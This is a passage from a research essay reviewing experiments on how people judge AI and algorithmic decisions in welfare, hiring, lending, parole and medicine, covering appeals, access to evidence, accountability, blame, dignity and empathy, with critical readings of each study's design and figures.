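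Wang and colleagues conclude that applicants value procedure partly for its own sake. They also mention that applicants might instead doubt that an employer whose system makes many mistakes would run a good appeal process, or take the offer of an appeal as a sign that the system is better than its stated error rate. A simpler explanation is that people count the availability of an appeal in a system's favour without adjusting its value for anything else. Respondents in the earlier conjoint studies also made little use of what the numbers meant outside the experiment.

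In the experiment, appeals and opt-outs together add about 28 points, so a system in which AI decides alone but offers both is roughly as attractive as one in which a human decides and offers neither. However, both safeguards give the applicant access to a human, and someone who accepts a machine's decision only if a person will redo it on request has accepted little machine authority. Both safeguards were also free and instant in the experiment, while real appeals take time and effort.

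### A human reviewer or an independent one

Suppose the claimant can appeal either to another clerk in the same office or to an outside tribunal's program. She should choose the clerk if she wants a human reviewer, and the program if she wants a reviewer with no stake in defending the first decision. She would also want to know whether the reviewer can overturn the refusal or only recommend that the office reconsider it.

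Neither experiment offered a choice like this. In the hiring study, the reviewer was always human, and respondents learned nothing about the reviewer's independence or powers. The loan study doesn't settle whether participants cared who heard the appeal. They rated the procedure about the same whether Kim appealed to the same system or to a new human, but only the appeal to the same system let Kim add information. If participants valued both new information and a new reviewer, the two advantages could have cancelled out. The human was also independent of the first decision, so even a clear preference for that appeal would not have shown whether participants wanted a human reviewer or an independent one.

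The one difference between the two appeals was that participants considered the procedure more ethical when a new human heard the appeal, even if an employee had already overseen the first decision. This looks like a slight agent objection, but the comparison was one of several that the researchers had not planned in advance, so the result may be due to chance.

Yurrita and colleagues describe an earlier experiment, from 2022, in which Henrietta Lyons and three co-authors showed each participant several kinds of appeal. When participants had to trade features against each other, they put the type of review and the time it took ahead of who carried it out. They thought the fairest appeal was one that let them submit new information, because it gave them a voice. Kim's readers each saw only one kind of appeal, which may be why they rated the two kinds alike.

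Still, people generally prefer a human reviewer. *Algorithmic Decisions, Desire for Control, and the Preference for Human Review* (Lyons, Miller and Velloso, 2023) proposes that this is because people think a human is easier to influence. In the paper's online study, people who wanted more control over their lives had a stronger preference for human review. Participants valued interacting with a reviewer because it let them influence the reviewer and make sure the reviewer understood.

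On this account, much of the preference for a human reviewer is a preference for better odds, which makes it an outcome objection. The preference also conflicts with independence. A claimant benefits if she can sway the reviewer with an account of her overdue wages, but other claimants with weak cases could sway the same reviewer with a good story. Leventhal's list also includes consistency and the suppression of bias, and some of Kim's readers noticed the conflict. They rated the process as slightly less consistent and more biased when an employee oversaw it, while 47 of the 267 wrote that applicants should be able to discuss or negotiate the decision with a person.

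When asked what they would challenge about a decision, people mostly name something other than the use of a machine. Before their main experiment, Yurrita and colleagues asked 58 people what they would want to contest about a refused home loan. Twenty-eight named the factors behind the decision or the weight each one carried, and ten named the use of AI. Those ten often had a practical complaint, that an algorithm can't judge individual circumstances.

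### Reasons without evidence

People also need enough information to challenge a decision on appeal. In *Beyond Explanation*, Stewart (2026) gives the example of a bank's algorithm that rejects a woman's loan application for "insufficient credit history and high debt-to-income ratio". She understands the decision but can't tell whether it is correct without checking the data the bank used, finding out whether different data would change the result, and comparing her treatment with that of similar applicants.

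Stewart lists five points at which a challenge can fail:

- The person gets no reason.
- She gets a reason but can't check it.
- She has evidence but nowhere to take it.
- There is an appeal, but no standards say when it should succeed.
- She wins, and nobody corrects the decision.

Laws that require explanations deal with the first of these. To see how much the second matters, Stewart collected 168 legal challenges to algorithmic decisions from 2012 to 2025, of which 120 had ended. Challengers who had at least some access to evidence about the system succeeded in 101 of 109 cases, and those with none succeeded in 1 of 11. Among challengers with evidence, the quality of the explanation made no difference. Of those with detailed explanations, 34 of 36 succeeded, as did 33 of 35 with no explanation. All four challengers with a detailed explanation but no evidence lost.

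These figures are a poor guide to how access to evidence would affect the people who now lack it. As Stewart acknowledges, lawyers turn down cases they can't prove, and judges may be readier to order disclosure when a case already looks strong. In doubtful cases, Stewart also counted challengers as having partial access if they could make specific, testable claims about the system, which people with good cases are more likely to be able to do. Eleven cases is also a very small group. But the argument doesn't depend on the count, because a person who can't see the figure a program used can't show that it is wrong, however clearly the letter explains what the figure meant.

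Stewart proposes a right to test the system. After an adverse decision, a person could submit up to 50 altered versions of her application and see how the result changed, without seeing the program's code. In his example, Maria, who is 58, gets a hiring score of 0.42 when she needs 0.60. She changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011 and the score rises to 0.71. The employer then has to justify the difference. This goes further than the counterfactual explanations in the loan experiment and the German letters because Maria chooses what to vary, whereas an employer who writes the explanation can pick a harmless factor and leave out her age.

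Testing works best on details that should not matter. If the welfare claimant enters a lower income and the program approves her, she learns only that income counts, which she already knew. To find the error, she still needs the figure itself. People may also disagree about which details should matter. An organisation could also make its program behave well only during tests, as some carmakers did with emissions. Stewart suggests unannounced inspections to catch this.

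This kind of access might do little for public acceptance. Kim's readers valued an appeal as much without an explanation as with one, so a bank could gain most of the approval that an appeal brings by announcing a process that hardly anyone could use successfully.

### Who should hear the appeal

*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) recommends that companies have an internal appeal unit, separate from the people responsible for the first decision, and let people appeal further to an outside ombudsman, tribunal or regulator. For public agencies, it recommends administrative or judicial review based on the case record. Affected people should be able to see how to challenge a decision and get a prompt, impartial reconsideration, an explanation and a remedy.

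Policymakers tend to turn to existing bodies to hear these appeals. *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021) examined policy submissions on contesting algorithmic decisions and found that most proposed the usual complaints procedures, ombudsmen and review bodies. Few addressed whether procedures designed to catch human errors and biases would also catch a program's. A reviewer used to looking for carelessness or prejudice may find nothing wrong in a claimant's file if the program correctly applied a faulty rule. The reviewer may also see only what the program produced. If the file contains a monthly income figure but no payroll record to check it against, even an independent reviewer with full power to overturn a refusal will probably confirm it.

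People who receive such decisions rarely deal with them alone. *Understanding Decision Subjects' Needs and Perceptions Towards Contestable AI Systems* (Yurrita Semperena, 2025), a dissertation that includes the loan experiment, also reports interviews about a system for detecting illegal holiday rentals. The interviews showed that people worked with officials and third parties to understand a decision, and relied on others for support in contesting it. An appeal form designed for a confident individual with a clear argument would fail many of them. An adviser who has seen several letters about overdue wages might recognise the fault faster than the claimant or the reviewer.

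Even a good appeal process helps only those who appeal. If the claimant wins, she gets her money, but the program keeps misreading the wages of people who assumed the letter was right. Stewart therefore wants a successful challenge to lead to changes in the system as well as help the person who brought it.

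## Does it matter who answers for the decision and who takes the blame?

Suppose a tribunal finds that the program misread the claimant's wages. Somebody still has to explain why the office didn't notice, and make sure it doesn't happen again. The office could put forward the officials who run the program, or the company that built it, as account givers. They could answer to politicians, experts or a panel of citizens, who would be the account holders.

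### Who should answer, and to whom

In *When artificial intelligence meets accountability*, Wang and colleagues asked 978 people in China to rate arrangements of this kind. Participants imagined they would soon receive a welfare subsidy. An AI system from a private company calculated the amount, and staff at the social security bureau confirmed it. Either the AI system itself, its developers or the officials operating it had to answer for the decision to a supervisory group, made up of political leaders, of experts or of citizens. Each participant read three of the nine versions and rated them for fairness, acceptability and trust on 7-point scales.

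Officials did best as account givers (those who answer for the decision), and the AI system did worst. Citizens were the most popular account holders (those to whom the account giver answers), and experts were the least popular. The researchers had expected experts to beat citizens because experts understand the technology, and suggest as an explanation that people in China see experts as close to the government.

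These differences are tiny. On trust, officials beat developers by d = 0.15, and human account givers beat the AI system by 0.03. Citizens beat experts by 0.13 and political leaders by 0.09. Even the largest of these falls short of the 0.2 that conventionally counts as small. (The paper also puts the officials' lead over developers at 0.298 points, which is too large to match a d of 0.15, given its other figures. It may be their lead over the AI system.)

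Wang and colleagues expect the effects to be larger when something has gone wrong. That is plausible, since someone about to receive money has little reason to ask who would answer for a mistake. But the researchers excluded 578 of their 1,672 recruits because they failed an attention check, which asked who had to answer to whom. People can't be reassured by an arrangement they haven't taken in, so the effect on the general public might be even smaller.

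The most popular arrangement may not be the most useful. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that citizens often have no practical way to hold an agency to account, and that officials may become scapegoats for a system they can't see into. The official who took the claimant's phone call, for example, couldn't explain anything.

All nine versions had an account giver and an account holder, so the experiment compares forms of accountability. It doesn't measure how much worse people would think of a program that nobody answers for.

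### What an overseer adds

Waldman and Martin included machine decisions with no safeguards. Programs that the organisation told citizens about but nobody oversaw averaged −3.86 on the scale from −100 to 100, between the averages for programs with a professional overseer and programs with neither oversight nor notice.

After adjustment for the other details of the cases, having an overseer raised a program's perceived legitimacy by about 34 points compared with having no safeguards. Each 10-percentage-point increase in a program's error rate lowered its perceived legitimacy by about 11 points. Respondents would therefore consider a program that is wrong 40% of the time but has an overseer about as legitimate as one that is wrong 10% of the time and has no safeguards.

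That judgement might be justified if the overseer caught most of the errors. But respondents read only that the organisation "hires a professional to oversee the decision", and the stated error rate was no lower when it did. They didn't learn whether the professional could reverse a decision or had to answer to anybody. This is hardly accountability in Bovens's sense, because the organisation picks and pays its own overseer and no outsider can demand an explanation.

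An overseer also did more for legitimacy when the decision was more important. Compared with notice alone, an overseer added about 19 points for parole, 17 for police patrols, 13 for health services and 9 for school funding, but made no clear difference for potholes. Waldman and Martin had predicted the opposite pattern.

### A program that nobody can challenge

In *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025) treat the use of AI as a form of delegation. They say that anyone who hands over a task risks being unable to judge how well it is done (assessability), take it back (dependency) or challenge the result (contestability).

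They analysed answers from 1,198 people in the UK, who each read about tax returns, welfare claims and bail. In one version of each case, human officials did the work. In another, AI did it with various benefits, such as speed, consistency or lower costs. The other three versions repeated the benefits and added one problem. For welfare, the problems were:

- **Dependency:** the agency has dismissed so many staff that it can barely correct the AI and could not go back to human assessment.
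- **Contestability:** overworked officials approve most decisions without a proper review, and appeals go to an AI before any human sees them.
- **Assessability:** the developer keeps the criteria secret, and rejection letters give only generic reasons.

The table shows how each AI version changed people's answers compared with the human version, averaged over the three cases. Both scales run from 1 to 7.

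| | Trust in government | Feeling of losing control |
|---|---|---|
| AI with benefits | +0.51 | +0.36 |
| AI with benefits and dependency | −0.51 | +1.29 |
| AI with benefits and poor contestability | −0.45 | +1.22 |
| AI with benefits and poor assessability | −0.55 | +1.29 |

The rise in trust in the first row is not surprising, because the human versions emphasized delays, mistakes and inconsistency. Comparing the AI versions with each other is more informative, because a machine did the work, with the same benefits, in both. Poor contestability lowered trust by 0.96 points (from +0.51 to −0.45), which looks like a strong procedural objection.

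The wording may exaggerate it, though. The contestability text for taxes ends by calling the system a "dehumanised bureaucratic apparatus", which could also lead readers to object that it is not human. The texts also mention uncorrected errors, so some readers may have been reacting to bad results.

People felt less in control even when they read only about the AI's benefits. This could be an agent objection, but readers evidently also inferred that the government depended on AI, which the favourable text did not say. In a pre-test with 301 people, those who read that text agreed 0.81 points more strongly than readers of the human version that the government could no longer function without AI. The dependency text, which says so outright, raised agreement by 1.57 points, about twice as much. One of the two questions about control also asked whether "anonymous forces" make the decisions that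 affect people's lives, a phrase that fits a computer better than an official.

For welfare alone, trust was only 0.20 points lower with the hard-to-challenge AI than with human officials, a difference that could be due to chance. Those officials took four to six weeks to handle a standard claim, and months during a downturn. Readers seem to have trusted a government with a slow human office about as little as one with a fast program that claimants could hardly challenge.

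The 0.96 points equal about 0.67 standard deviations, more than four times the largest effect in the Chinese experiment. People may care more about being able to challenge a decision than about who answers for it. But the British text described a system that was already failing people, while in the Chinese story nothing had gone wrong.

Wuttke and colleagues did not include a version in which human officials were as hard to challenge as the AI. Such offices exist, and participants might have objected as strongly to overworked clerks who reject every appeal unread. Without that comparison, we can't tell whether people object more to a hard-to-challenge decision when a machine makes it or object equally whoever makes it.

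### Willingness to take legal action

A court can hold decision-makers to account, but only if someone brings a case. Some legal scholars worry that people wronged by an algorithm will give up because they can't tell who is responsible or how to prove a mistake.

*Assessing and Suing an Algorithm* (Treyger, Taylor and colleagues, 2023), a study by the research organisation RAND, tested this on 5,000 Americans using two stories. In one, an employer turns down a well-qualified applicant. In the other, a state agency wrongly flags an eligible claimant's application for unemployment benefits as possible fraud and denies it. (A real program in Michigan produced thousands of false fraud findings between 2013 and 2015.) Either humans or an AI algorithm made the assessment. Respondents said whether the process was fair and what they would do if it happened to them. Figures in the table are percentages.

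| | Hiring: AI | Hiring: human | Benefits: AI | Benefits: human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thought the process was unfair | 65 | 23 | 70 | 42 |
| Of these, would complain or appeal | 49 | 46 | 87 | 80 |
| Of these, would join a class action | 48 | 42 | 61 | 56 |
| Of these, would file a lawsuit | 25 | 28 | 43 | 41 |

Treyger and colleagues conclude that algorithms don't discourage people from taking legal action and may slightly encourage it. The comparison in the lower three rows is imperfect, however, because it covers only people who thought the process was unfair. Only 23% thought so when the recruiters were human, and they may be unusually ready to complain about anything.

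Multiplying the first two rows avoids this problem. About 61% of those who read about the benefits algorithm thought it was unfair and would complain or appeal, compared with 33% of those who read about human officials. For hiring, the figures are 32% and 11%. An agency that switches to an algorithm might therefore face many more complaints, mainly because more people would think its decisions unfair.

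These judgements seem to have more to do with accuracy than with bias. In the hiring story, nearly 80% agreed that the algorithm might not identify the best candidates, and nearly 60% said the same of the human recruiters. The shares who agreed that the algorithm and the recruiters might be biased against certain groups differed by only a few points.

The stories did not identify who would answer for a mistake. An employer or a state agency was behind the decision in every version, so respondents could expect to complain about that organisation whether or not it had used an algorithm. At least in their own predictions, they did not let the organisation avoid responsibility by using one.

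### Blame for a machine's mistake

People can be angry about an algorithm's mistake without blaming the algorithm. In *To err is human, not algorithmic* (Renier, Schmid Mast and Bekbergenova, 2021), participants read about John, whose job or mortgage application was wrongly rejected by either a human or an algorithm. The table gives the average reactions of the 709 people included in the analysis, on a scale from 1 to 5.

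| | Algorithm | Human |
|---|---|---|
| The mistake is acceptable | 2.59 | 2.81 |
| The decision-maker is to blame | 3.38 | 3.81 |
| The decision-maker is accountable | 3.23 | 3.85 |
| The decision-maker deserves forgiveness | 2.47 | 2.75 |
| Improve the algorithm / train the person | 4.64 | 4.17 |
| Stop using the algorithm / fire the person | 3.38 | 2.44 |

Participants blamed the algorithm less than the human, but they forgave it less and were more willing to get rid of it. They seem to have treated it more like a faulty appliance than a wrongdoer. The last row is not a fair comparison, though, because firing someone, unlike switching off a program, takes away their living.

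This pattern changed little with the severity of the consequences or with whether John wanted a job or a mortgage. Telling people that algorithms outperform humans at the task, rather than only match them, made no detectable difference to how they reacted to the algorithm's mistake.

"Accountable" has a looser meaning here than in Bovens's definition. One item was whether the decision-maker was "fully responsible for the mistake", which is a question about fault. An agency can answer for its program's mistakes, so the algorithm's lower score doesn't show that people want less accountability when a machine decides.

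It also leaves open where the rest of the blame goes, because Renier and colleagues didn't ask whether the employer, the bank or the developer was at fault. They asked whether people would keep using the company, and the answers were almost the same for the algorithm (2.80) and the human (2.83). If the rest of the blame had gone to the company, we might expect people to be more inclined to leave it in the algorithm's case.

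Waldman and Martin found that each additional 10 percentage points of errors lowered the legitimacy of human decisions by about 15 points, compared with 11 for a program's decisions. This is consistent with people blaming algorithms less, but not with their being less accepting of algorithms' mistakes. However, John's story is about one person and one mistake, while Waldman and Martin's respondents saw error rates of up to 50%. People may think that officials who are wrong half the time don't care, but that a program with the same record is just badly made.

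### Blame for a judge who takes advice

When an algorithm only advises, people can still blame the human who decides. Legal scholars and ethicists have worried that this gives officials a reason to follow advice they doubt. A judge who follows an algorithm can point to its score if the decision turns out badly, but a judge who ignores it has to explain why.

In *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers*, Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy looked for this shift of blame in two preregistered studies. In their story, a judge gives probation to a repeat drunk driver, who drives drunk again and kills a pedestrian. Depending on the version, the judge either decides alone or first gets a recommendation of probation or prison from an algorithm, a probation officer or both. Respondents rated how much the judge was to blame.

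In the first study, which pooled two American samples of about 2,800 people, blame did not shift as predicted. People blamed a judge who followed the algorithm more than a judge who decided alone, by 9% of the scale. They also blamed a judge who ignored the algorithm more than one who decided alone, by about 6%. The difference in blame between following and ignoring the algorithm could be due to chance, and so could the difference between advice from an algorithm and advice from a probation officer. In the second study, with 1,423 people, neither increase was statistically clear.

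People blamed the algorithm when it had recommended probation, but they didn't blame the judge any less. One explanation is that they expect judges to think for themselves because, as one respondent put it, "they hold the office". In a mediation analysis in the second study, the belief that the judge should have relied more on his or her own judgement accounted for about 66% of the effect of following the algorithm. This figure deserves little weight, since the total effect was not clearly different from zero and Ozer and colleagues say that the estimate is not very robust.

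The averages don't show how much blame varied with trust in experts. When the judge ignored the algorithm, the people who trusted experts most blamed the judge about 33% more than those who trusted them least. The public may therefore disagree about whether a judge who overrules an algorithm is being reckless or sensible.

Despite these results, judges may still follow advice they doubt, because they act on the reaction they expect from the public. Ozer and colleagues cite Albright's research on bail in Kentucky, where a lenient recommendation made a lenient decision about 50% more likely in borderline cases. Albright suggests that judges expect some of the blame for a mistake to fall on the recommendation. That expectation could affect their decisions even if it is wrong.

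Ozer's judge also made only one kind of mistake, releasing someone dangerous. If a judge follows an algorithm and jails someone who would have done no harm, no accident or victim makes the news. The public can hardly blame anyone for a mistake it never learns about, so judges may have more reason to follow advice to jail people than advice to release them.

### Who decides and who answers

None of these experiments varied who made the decision independently of who had to answer for it. Wang's group varied who had to answer for the subsidies, but AI had calculated all of them. Waldman and Martin mentioned oversight only for machines, and Wuttke's group described problems of control only for AI. The RAND and Renier studies varied the decision-maker without saying who would have to answer for the decision, and in Ozer's study, a judge always made the decision.

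The conjoint experiment on hiring comes closest to testing whether it matters who answers for a decision. It independently varied whether a human or an AI made the final decision, whether applicants could appeal, and whether outside experts audited the system. But nobody in the experiment had to explain a decision to someone who could penalise them.

We therefore don't know how much of the preference for human officials is a preference for having someone who answers for the decision. Telling readers that the head of the office is accountable for it might narrow the gap between clerk and program. Or it might help both equally, as a hearing did in the robot judge experiments, and leave the gap unchanged.

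An experiment to settle this would have to be large. Suppose accountability helped the program 0.15 standard deviations more than it helped the clerk, about the largest effect in the Chinese study. With one rating from each person, researchers would need nearly 6,000 people for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The experiment might find a larger effect, and so need fewer people, if it used a story in which the office has already made a mistake.

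Another useful study would compare a program whose supervisor answers to a tribunal with a clerk who answers to nobody. An office that can't afford enough clerks might be able to afford one senior official with the power to correct the program and a duty to explain its mistakes. The office has no direct evidence on whether the public would prefer a program supervised this way to a clerk.

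## Which objections are to the machine as such?

Some claimants might still want a human to decide even if the office appoints that senior official, gives them a hearing and clear reasons, and shows that its program makes no more mistakes than a clerk. Psychologists have suggested that people object to a machine because it has no mind, overlooks what is unusual about a person, treats people like objects or lacks empathy. If a more accurate program or a better procedure would satisfy someone who raises one of these objections, they are objecting to the outcome or the procedure, even though all four sound like agent objections.

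### Thinking and feeling

In *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions*, Bigman and Gray had 241 people in the United States and Canada read about parole decisions. Some read that a state committee made the decisions, and others read that a supercomputer called CompNet did. Participants rated how acceptable this was on a 5-point scale, and the average was 3.42 for the committee and 1.80 for the computer.

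This gap is very large (d = 1.61, compared with an average of 0.45 for legal matters and public safety in the first meta-analysis), and the text probably widened it. Participants read that parole depends partly on the prisoner's remorse and on emotional testimony from victims, and that the committee included legal and mental health experts, whereas CompNet handled "calculations, estimates, and decision-making". They could reasonably expect such a computer to judge remorse poorly.

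Participants also rated the decider's capacity to think, plan and communicate, and its capacity to feel, which included pain, fear, compassion and guilt. The computer scored 2.73 out of 5 for thinking and 1.20 for feeling, while the committee scored 3.88 and 3.70. In a mediation analysis, the two ratings together accounted for about 60% of the gap in acceptability.

Someone who believes that a computer can't think properly expects it to make bad decisions. This is an objection to outcomes, and they may drop it as programs improve. It is much less clear what would satisfy someone who objects that a computer can't feel.

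Bigman and Gray also told people how a decision had turned out, to check whether they were simply expecting worse results from a machine. In one story, a boy will probably be paralysed unless he has an operation that carries a 5% risk of death, and nobody can reach his parents. Either a doctor or a computer decides to operate. When the boy recovered, participants rated the doctor 3.43 and the computer 2.71. In a separate study in which he died, the ratings were 2.81 and 1.91. Participants therefore rated the computer lower even after a good result, though one success is little evidence of what the computer would decide for the next patient.

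Success rates are more informative. When the doctor's and the computer's decisions both turned out well 75% of the time, only 7% of people chose the computer. When the computer's rate was 95% and the doctor's was still 75%, 72% chose the computer. The other 28% chose a doctor whose decisions went wrong five times as often. If they believed the figures, they are the people in these studies most likely to hold a strong agent objection.

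Bigman and Gray's finding that 93% chose the doctor when the rates were equal is compatible with Bansak and Paulson's, whose respondents chose the judge only about 54% of the time. Bigman and Gray's options differed only in whether a human decided, so even the mildest preference for a human settled the choice. Bansak and Paulson's profiles also differed in error rates, which often outweighed a mild preference for a human.

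Another study tested whether people would accept a machine more if it seemed to have feelings. Participants heard a recording of HealthComp, which either had a flat voice and described itself as having no emotions or had an expressive voice and described itself as able to feel. The expressive version raised ratings of its capacity to feel from 1.14 to 1.95 out of 5, but acceptability rose only from 2.29 to 2.43, which could be chance. Bigman and Gray suggest that a machine with feelings unnerves people, which may have cancelled out the benefit. But even the higher rating means that most listeners didn't really believe HealthComp could feel, so we can't tell how they would react if they did.

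### Unfamiliar reasoning

People may object less to the machine than to the way it reasons. Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, asked 150 Americans to choose between three equally accurate kinds of AI. The first could not explain its decisions. The second explained them accurately, but its reasoning could feel foreign to a human. The third also explained them accurately, and its designers had made it reason like "a thoughtful, informed person". Clear majorities preferred the third kind in 5 of 16 areas, including bail, medical allocation and military targeting. People were least likely to care which kind predicted the weather or scheduled meetings.

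This suggests that designers could address some of the objection without giving the decision to a human. But the evidence is limited, because the survey didn't include a human as an option, and "thoughtful" and "informed" are attractive words whatever they describe. People might have been happier with the unfamiliar reasoning if the survey had also described it as thoughtful.

People may also understand human reasoning less well than they think. In *Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence*, Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge ran experiments with 2,699 people and found that people resist medical AI partly because they find algorithms hard to understand and partly because they overestimate how well they understand how doctors decide. The welfare claimant might likewise feel that she could follow a clerk's reasoning when she knows as little about it as about the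 program's.

### Being a special case

Patients may worry that a machine is less able than a human to account for their unique characteristics and circumstances. Longoni and Bonezzi (2019) call this worry "uniqueness neglect" in *Resistance to medical Artificial Intelligence*. People who saw themselves as more unique resisted medical AI more. The resistance disappeared when the researchers described the AI's care as personalised or when the patient was someone else.

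Both results count against an agent objection. The personalised care still came from a machine, and a person who thinks it wrong in principle for machines to make medical decisions should think so whoever the patient is. The worry resembles the doubts about thoroughness in the robot judge experiments, and the claimant with the overdue wages had good reason for it. But it can't fully explain why people prefer humans, because most people who answer polls about bail or parole are thinking of somebody else's case and still want a human.

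Pezzo and Beckstead (2020) praised this research but thought it obscured a more encouraging result. In three of the experiments, participants compared a human with a machine that performed better and preferred the machine. Their average ratings ranged from 4.6 to 6.0 on a 7-point scale, where 4 meant no preference.

In their reply, *Resistance to medical artificial intelligence is an attribute in a compensatory decision* (2020), Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge agreed that people do not always reject a machine. They claimed that people weigh their preference for a human against other things, such as price and accuracy. Participants favoured a better machine, but less strongly than they favoured a human who was better by the same amount.

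A conjoint experiment by the same researchers estimated how much different attributes of a provider affected people's preferences. Being a machine had an average weight of about −30, compared with 27 for accuracy and −2 for price. Accuracy ranged only from 81% to 87%, and with a wider range it might well have mattered more than the type of provider. The weight on being a machine also varied widely between participants, with a standard deviation of 52. If the weights follow a bell curve, more than a quarter of participants preferred the machine.

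The two sides therefore disagree mainly about emphasis. Neither has shown how much of the remaining preference for humans is an objection to the machine as such. A patient who gives up some accuracy to see a human doctor may dislike machines, or she may expect the doctor to notice something about her that the accuracy figures don't cover.

### Being treated as an object

Some people think it is degrading for a machine to make decisions about a person, however good those decisions are. One argument is that a decision can show respect only if it comes from someone who recognises you as a fellow human being. If that is right, no improvement to a program would make its decisions respectful.

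*Medical AI and human dignity* (Formosa, Rogers and colleagues, 2022) looked for this reaction among 478 North Americans. Each participant read two or three short cases in which a health professional or an AI app used the same data to make a decision about them. Some cases involved a diagnosis of an anxiety disorder, an eye disease or skin cancer, and others a decision about whether the participant would get a kidney or a ventilator. The researchers varied the decision-maker, the kind of decision and whether the result was good or bad for the patient, in a 2 × 2 × 2 design.

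The table gives the average ratings for the kidney and ventilator cases, on scales from 1 to 5.

| | Human gives it | AI gives it | Human refuses | AI refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treats me like an object | 2.62 | 3.31 | 3.01 | 3.52 |
| Treats me with respect | 3.55 | 3.37 | 3.06 | 2.80 |

People felt more like an object when an AI gave them a kidney or ventilator (3.31) than when a human refused them one (3.01). Across all the cases, including the diagnoses, the AI scored about 0.5 to 0.7 points worse than the human on this measure, whatever the result. This is probably the best experimental evidence for an agent objection based on dignity, because the feeling persisted even when people got what they wanted.

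The ratings of respect are less clear. In the kidney and ventilator cases, they depended mostly on the result, and the differences between human and AI could be due to chance. In the diagnosis cases, participants rated the human 0.3 to 0.4 points more respectful than the AI, and the result mattered little. In their written explanations, participants also mentioned a respectful decision-maker more often in the diagnosis cases, while a good or bad result was among the most common themes in the kidney and ventilator cases. People may want personal attention from whoever examines them, but care mainly about the result when someone allocates a scarce kidney or ventilator.

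Some participants also seem to have taken the questions literally. One wrote that AI has no feelings "so there is no dignity or respect involved", which is true of an app but may not be a complaint about it. Humans can also make people feel like objects. One patient whom a human had refused wrote of being "treated as a number in an equation". That patient would be no happier with a clerk who applied the same formula by hand, so part of this objection is to formulas. The cases also don't mention any chance to ask questions or object, which participants may have expected from a doctor but not from an app.

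### Empathy and consistency

If people object to AI because it lacks feeling, a machine with empathy should be more acceptable to them. *Heartless Rulez! Mechanical objectivity, empathic understanding, and the permissibility of AI* (Schenk, 2025) tested this with 793 students at two Swiss universities. The students read about an AI that decides, with no human involved, whether to convict someone of an assault that caused minor injuries.

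The descriptions of the AI differed in two ways:

- **Mechanical objectivity:** the AI always reaches the same decision when the events are the same, or it may not.
- **Empathic understanding:** the AI can empathise with the accused and the victim, and this affects its decision, or it has no such ability.

Most students rated all four combinations, which gave 3,007 ratings of how acceptable it was for the AI to decide. Consistency raised acceptance by 0.26 points on a 5-point scale, and empathy raised it by 0.45. Empathy mattered nearly twice as much to students who valued relationships and helping others highly as to those who valued them little. Students who valued these things more were also more opposed to the AI in general. Students who were more interested in technology were more accepting of the AI, but consistency did not matter more to them.

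The decider was an AI in every version, so the students who rated the empathetic AI higher were objecting to something other than its being a machine. This seems to conflict with the recording of HealthComp, where a show of emotion did not clearly help. The results may differ because Schenk's students were told as a fact that the AI had empathy, while HealthComp's listeners had only the machine's own description. If an agency gave its program a sympathetic voice, the people dealing with it would be in the same position as HealthComp's listeners, and Schenk notes that critics consider such imitations deceptive.

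Students may also have valued empathy for practical reasons. They had read that it affected the decision, so they may have thought an AI with empathy would understand the motives better and reach a more accurate verdict. Others may have hoped for mercy. No version had a human judge, so we also can't tell whether an AI with both qualities would have been as acceptable as a human judge.

Schenk points out that consistency is a limited virtue. A program that discriminates against an ethnic group in the same way every time is consistent, as was the program that misread the overdue wages.

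### When people prefer a machine

A machine's lack of feeling, which people hold against it, can also count in its favour. *Artificial Intelligence Can't Be Charmed* (Claudy, Aquino and Graso, 2022) asked 118 people to imagine applying for a job at two companies, one where an experienced manager decides and one where an AI does. They rated the AI as more impartial, at 4.18 on a scale from −10 to 10 where positive numbers favoured the AI. Yet about 77% preferred the manager. They also thought the manager would give them a better chance of getting the job. One explained that the machine "doesn't take into account my charm".

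In a second experiment, 369 people chose between an impartial AI and a human with known prejudices, in cases about hiring, lay-offs, university admission and loans. When the human was prejudiced in their favour, 63% chose the human, compared with 19% when the human was prejudiced against them. When they didn't know which way the prejudice would go, 37% chose the human.

The first two figures suggest that people mostly wanted the better result for themselves. Self-interest doesn't obviously explain the last figure, because the people who chose the AI didn't know whether prejudice would help or hurt them. They may have valued impartiality for its own sake or just disliked the risk.

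The comparison also favoured the AI. The human openly preferred people of a certain race, gender, age or class, while the text described the AI as certain to ignore these traits. Participants couldn't choose an impartial human, so the result shows that many people would rather have a fair machine than a prejudiced official. A person could hold an agent objection and still make that choice.

A third experiment used a milder form of prejudice. People imagined being a shop manager whom others in the trade either respected or looked down on, and then chose between a human and an AI interviewer for a better job. Of those who imagined being looked down on, 41% chose the AI, compared with 19% of those who imagined being respected. Most people still wanted a human interviewer, even when they had reason to expect disdain.

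Claudy and colleagues note that people who benefit from favouritism may resist impartial machines. Some of the preference for human officials may therefore be an outcome objection from people who expect to do well with them. The claimant in the benefits office is less likely to benefit from favouritism than a well-spoken applicant with friends in the company.

### Can a machine answer for a decision?

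The discussion above treats not being human and not being accountable as separate faults, but they overlap if accountability requires a decision-maker who can feel guilt or suffer punishment. A program can do neither, so someone who objects that an AI will never suffer for its mistakes would then be objecting to something true of every machine.

The philosopher John Danaher describes a related problem, which he calls a "retribution gap". When a robot causes harm, people look for someone to punish, but the robot can't deserve punishment, and its makers and users may not deserve it either if they could not have foreseen the harm.

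Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Three-Dimensional Motivation Theory of Algorithm Rejection*, also link responsibility to having a mind. They argue that people see less point in relying on algorithms because they think algorithms lack the mind needed to bear moral responsibility. They cite research in which patients felt less responsible for a medical choice when they followed a doctor's advice, but not when they followed an algorithm's. This argument applies mainly to people who choose whose advice to follow, unlike the welfare claimant, who made no decision and has no responsibility to pass on.

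The idea could also change how we read Bigman and Gray's results, because their scale for the capacity to feel included guilt, fear and pain, which a person would need in order to suffer from blame or punishment. People who gave CompNet a low score on that scale may have wanted compassion for the prisoner, or they may have wanted someone who would be sorry about a mistake.

One reply is that people and institutions can answer for things that can't answer for themselves. A factory owner may have to compensate a worker whom a machine injures, even though the machine feels no remorse. Bovens's definition of accountability allows for this. Courts also order organisations to pay, though organisations have no feelings either. Being human doesn't guarantee accountability. American jurors, for example, normally give no reasons for a verdict and face no penalty for getting it wrong.

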